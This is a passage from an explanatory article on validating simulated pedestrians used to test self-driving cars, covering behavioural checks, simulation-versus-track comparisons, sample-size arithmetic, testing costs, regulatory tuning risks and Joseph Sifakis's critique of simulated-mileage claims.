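A tester should therefore compare simulated and real pedestrians on the full distributions of accepted gaps, waiting times, walking speeds and PET, and on how often they turn back. The comparison should use a junction that supplied no data for the model, because a model can pick up peculiarities of the junctions it was built from, such as a blocked view or the timing of nearby traffic lights. The tester would record people and traffic at the new junction, run the simulated pedestrian in the same traffic, and leave the model unchanged whatever the result.

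The car under test may drive in unfamiliar ways, such as creeping forward, braking late, or stopping and then setting off again. Some checks of the pedestrian's response don't need human data. If a car is farther away but otherwise the same, the pedestrian shouldn't be less willing to cross. If a car has stopped and stays stopped, the pedestrian should eventually cross. Some of the individuals simulated by COMMOTIONS fail this second check, and CARLA's AI walker can fail it too.

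To test subtler responses, researchers can show people the same unusual driving in virtual reality and compare their choices with the model's. They would have to allow for some people being more cautious in a headset.

**The same failures and rankings.** Even a simulated pedestrian that passes every behavioural check might not improve the test of the car. To find out whether it does, a tester has to run the same driving software in simulation and in physical tests, then compare the failures and rankings. One option for the physical test is what the EU regulation calls vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a real car responds to a virtual environment, for example by braking on a track for a simulated pedestrian who hesitates.

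A high rate of agreement between the two kinds of test can hide a serious weakness. Consider this invented example of 100 scenes:

| | Car fails on the track | Car passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Car fails in simulation | 4 | 2 |
| Car passes in simulation | 4 | 90 |

Simulation and track agreed in 94 scenes, but the simulation found only four of the eight failures seen on the track. An assessor should ask for the share of track failures found in simulation as well as the overall agreement. Comparing rankings requires enough cars, because two random rankings match exactly one time in six with three cars, but only one time in 120 with five.

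### How far the published models have got

None of the leading models has passed the whole sequence.

| Model | Known regularities | Distributions at new places | Unfamiliar driving | Same failures and rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's AI walker | Reproduces few | No evidence | Can wait needlessly for a stopped car | No evidence |
| COMMOTIONS | Reproduces several | Matched who went first in a simulator experiment not used for fitting | Some individuals never cross in front of a stopped car | No evidence |
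| Learned pedestrian of Wang, Ebel and colleagues | Right direction for all ten tested, with weak tests for some | Worked on a new map, without human data for comparison | Adapted after retraining, without human data for comparison | No evidence |
| Near-conflict model of Pu and colleagues | Reproduced how often people give way | Tested on new encounters from the same footage | No evidence | No evidence |

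COMMOTIONS has the best evidence on how often people choose to cross, but that evidence comes from a simulator, not a new street. Wang, Dogar and colleagues recommend checking such models against larger real-world datasets. They also note that the model leaves out group behaviour, cultural norms and eye contact, all of which could make people cross differently from one street to another.

The last column is empty because researchers have compared simulated pedestrians mainly with each other or with real people, not with physical tests of the same car. The experiment in which learned traffic changed the ranking of driving programs did not include a physical test to check which ranking was right.

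### How many different people?

A realistic model is of little use if the tester runs it with too few individuals. When Wang, Dogar and colleagues searched for the worst timing for each of 100 simulated individuals, eight had a PET below 1.5 s. Suppose that 8% of pedestrians would produce such a near miss at their own worst timing. If a tester draws n individuals at random and runs each at that timing, the chance of meeting at least one of them is:

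P(at least one) = 1 − 0.92ⁿ

| Individuals drawn | Chance of at least one near miss |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34% |
| 20 | 81% |
| 36 | 95% |
| 56 | 99% |

The draws have to be independent. Repeated runs of the same individual don't count as separate draws, so each set of 20 COMMOTIONS runs in the comparison with the AI walker contains only five.

Even 36 draws may be far too few, because the calculation assumes that the tester knows everyone's worst timing. The eight individuals had low PETs mostly when the car started 6 to 10 s away, and only in some runs. If each produced a near miss in one run out of five, the overall rate would be 1.6%, and the tester would need 186 draws.

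With eight cases in 100, the true share in the simulated population could plausibly be anywhere from 4%, which would require about 70 draws, to 15%, which would require about 20. The 8% figure also applies only to CARLA's controller. A different car might have trouble with different people, so a tester can't keep the same eight individuals as a permanent list of difficult pedestrians.

### Cost, repeatability and tuning to the model

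Wang, Dogar and colleagues, whose search took 6,000 runs, warn that the computing cost could limit larger test programmes. Collecting data on real pedestrians would probably cost more. To measure a crossing rate of around 50% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need nearly 400 independent decisions for each combination of gap and car speed. Four gaps and three speeds would take about 4,600 decisions at a single location. The cost is easier to justify if several companies share the data, since the same measurements can be used to check each company's simulation.

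A variable pedestrian also makes it harder to tell whether a software update caused a failure. Suppose an update raises a car's failure rate from 2% to 4%. The tester would need about 1,140 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A script that reliably triggers the fault could reveal it in one run, so scripts are worth keeping for checking updates. Physical tests aren't perfectly repeatable either, and Euro NCAP allows a difference of 2 km/h in impact speed when it checks predictions.

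If regulators chose one official pedestrian model, manufacturers could tune their cars to it. If the official pedestrian never stepped into a short gap, for example, a car might stop slowing down when someone is waiting at the kerb. Euro NCAP faces the same problem with its dummies, which is presumably one reason it chooses its track checks at random. Regulators could similarly keep some simulated individuals secret, and preferably also a second model built on different assumptions, since new individuals drawn from the same model would lack any behaviour that the model leaves out.

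### Ten billion miles without a theory of coverage

In an October 2026 interview with 肖, Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the 2007 Turing Award, makes a broader objection. He calls an American company's claim to have driven 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident technically meaningless. He argues that simulated miles must be related to real ones and that the company must state the conditions, including the weather, the roads and the car's configuration.

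Sifakis's deeper complaint is that nobody has a theory of coverage for self-driving cars. Engineers testing ordinary software can use a coverage criterion, such as running every branch of the code at least once. He wants a comparable way to show that tests have covered every possible dangerous situation. Without one, he says, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

By one estimate, driving involves about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Engineers can check each one separately, but they also have to check sequences of them, and there are 225 possible sequences of two and 3,375 of three, even without a pedestrian. If a tester describes the pedestrian with six quantities, such as starting position and walking speed, and tries ten values of each, every scene has a million versions. Even then, the tests could miss a failure that occurs between two of the values tried.

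The EU regulation requires approval authorities to choose test cases with "sufficient test coverage for all scenarios", but that passage gives no way to measure whether coverage is sufficient.

Scripted pedestrians strengthen Sifakis's point about mileage. Ten billion simulated miles without an accident would be strong evidence of a very low accident rate if those miles were a fair sample of real driving. But if no simulated pedestrian ever falls over in a crosswalk, as a toddler did in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco, simulating another ten billion miles won't show how the car responds to a fall.

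But Sifakis sets a standard that few safety decisions about road vehicles could meet. He also has a stake in the industry, as chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Cao Cao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. He prefers China's approach of setting rules and testing for compliance to the American reliance on statistics that companies publish themselves.

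Testers who can't cover all pedestrian behaviour could at least estimate how much their simulations leave out. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method that bases this kind of estimate on the number of things seen exactly once. If researchers classify 10,000 recorded crossings and find 12 kinds of behaviour that each occurred once, then about 12 in 10,000 future crossings should involve a kind they haven't seen. The estimate depends on how finely they divide behaviour into kinds, and applies only to places and conditions like those in the recordings. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen behaviour would be.
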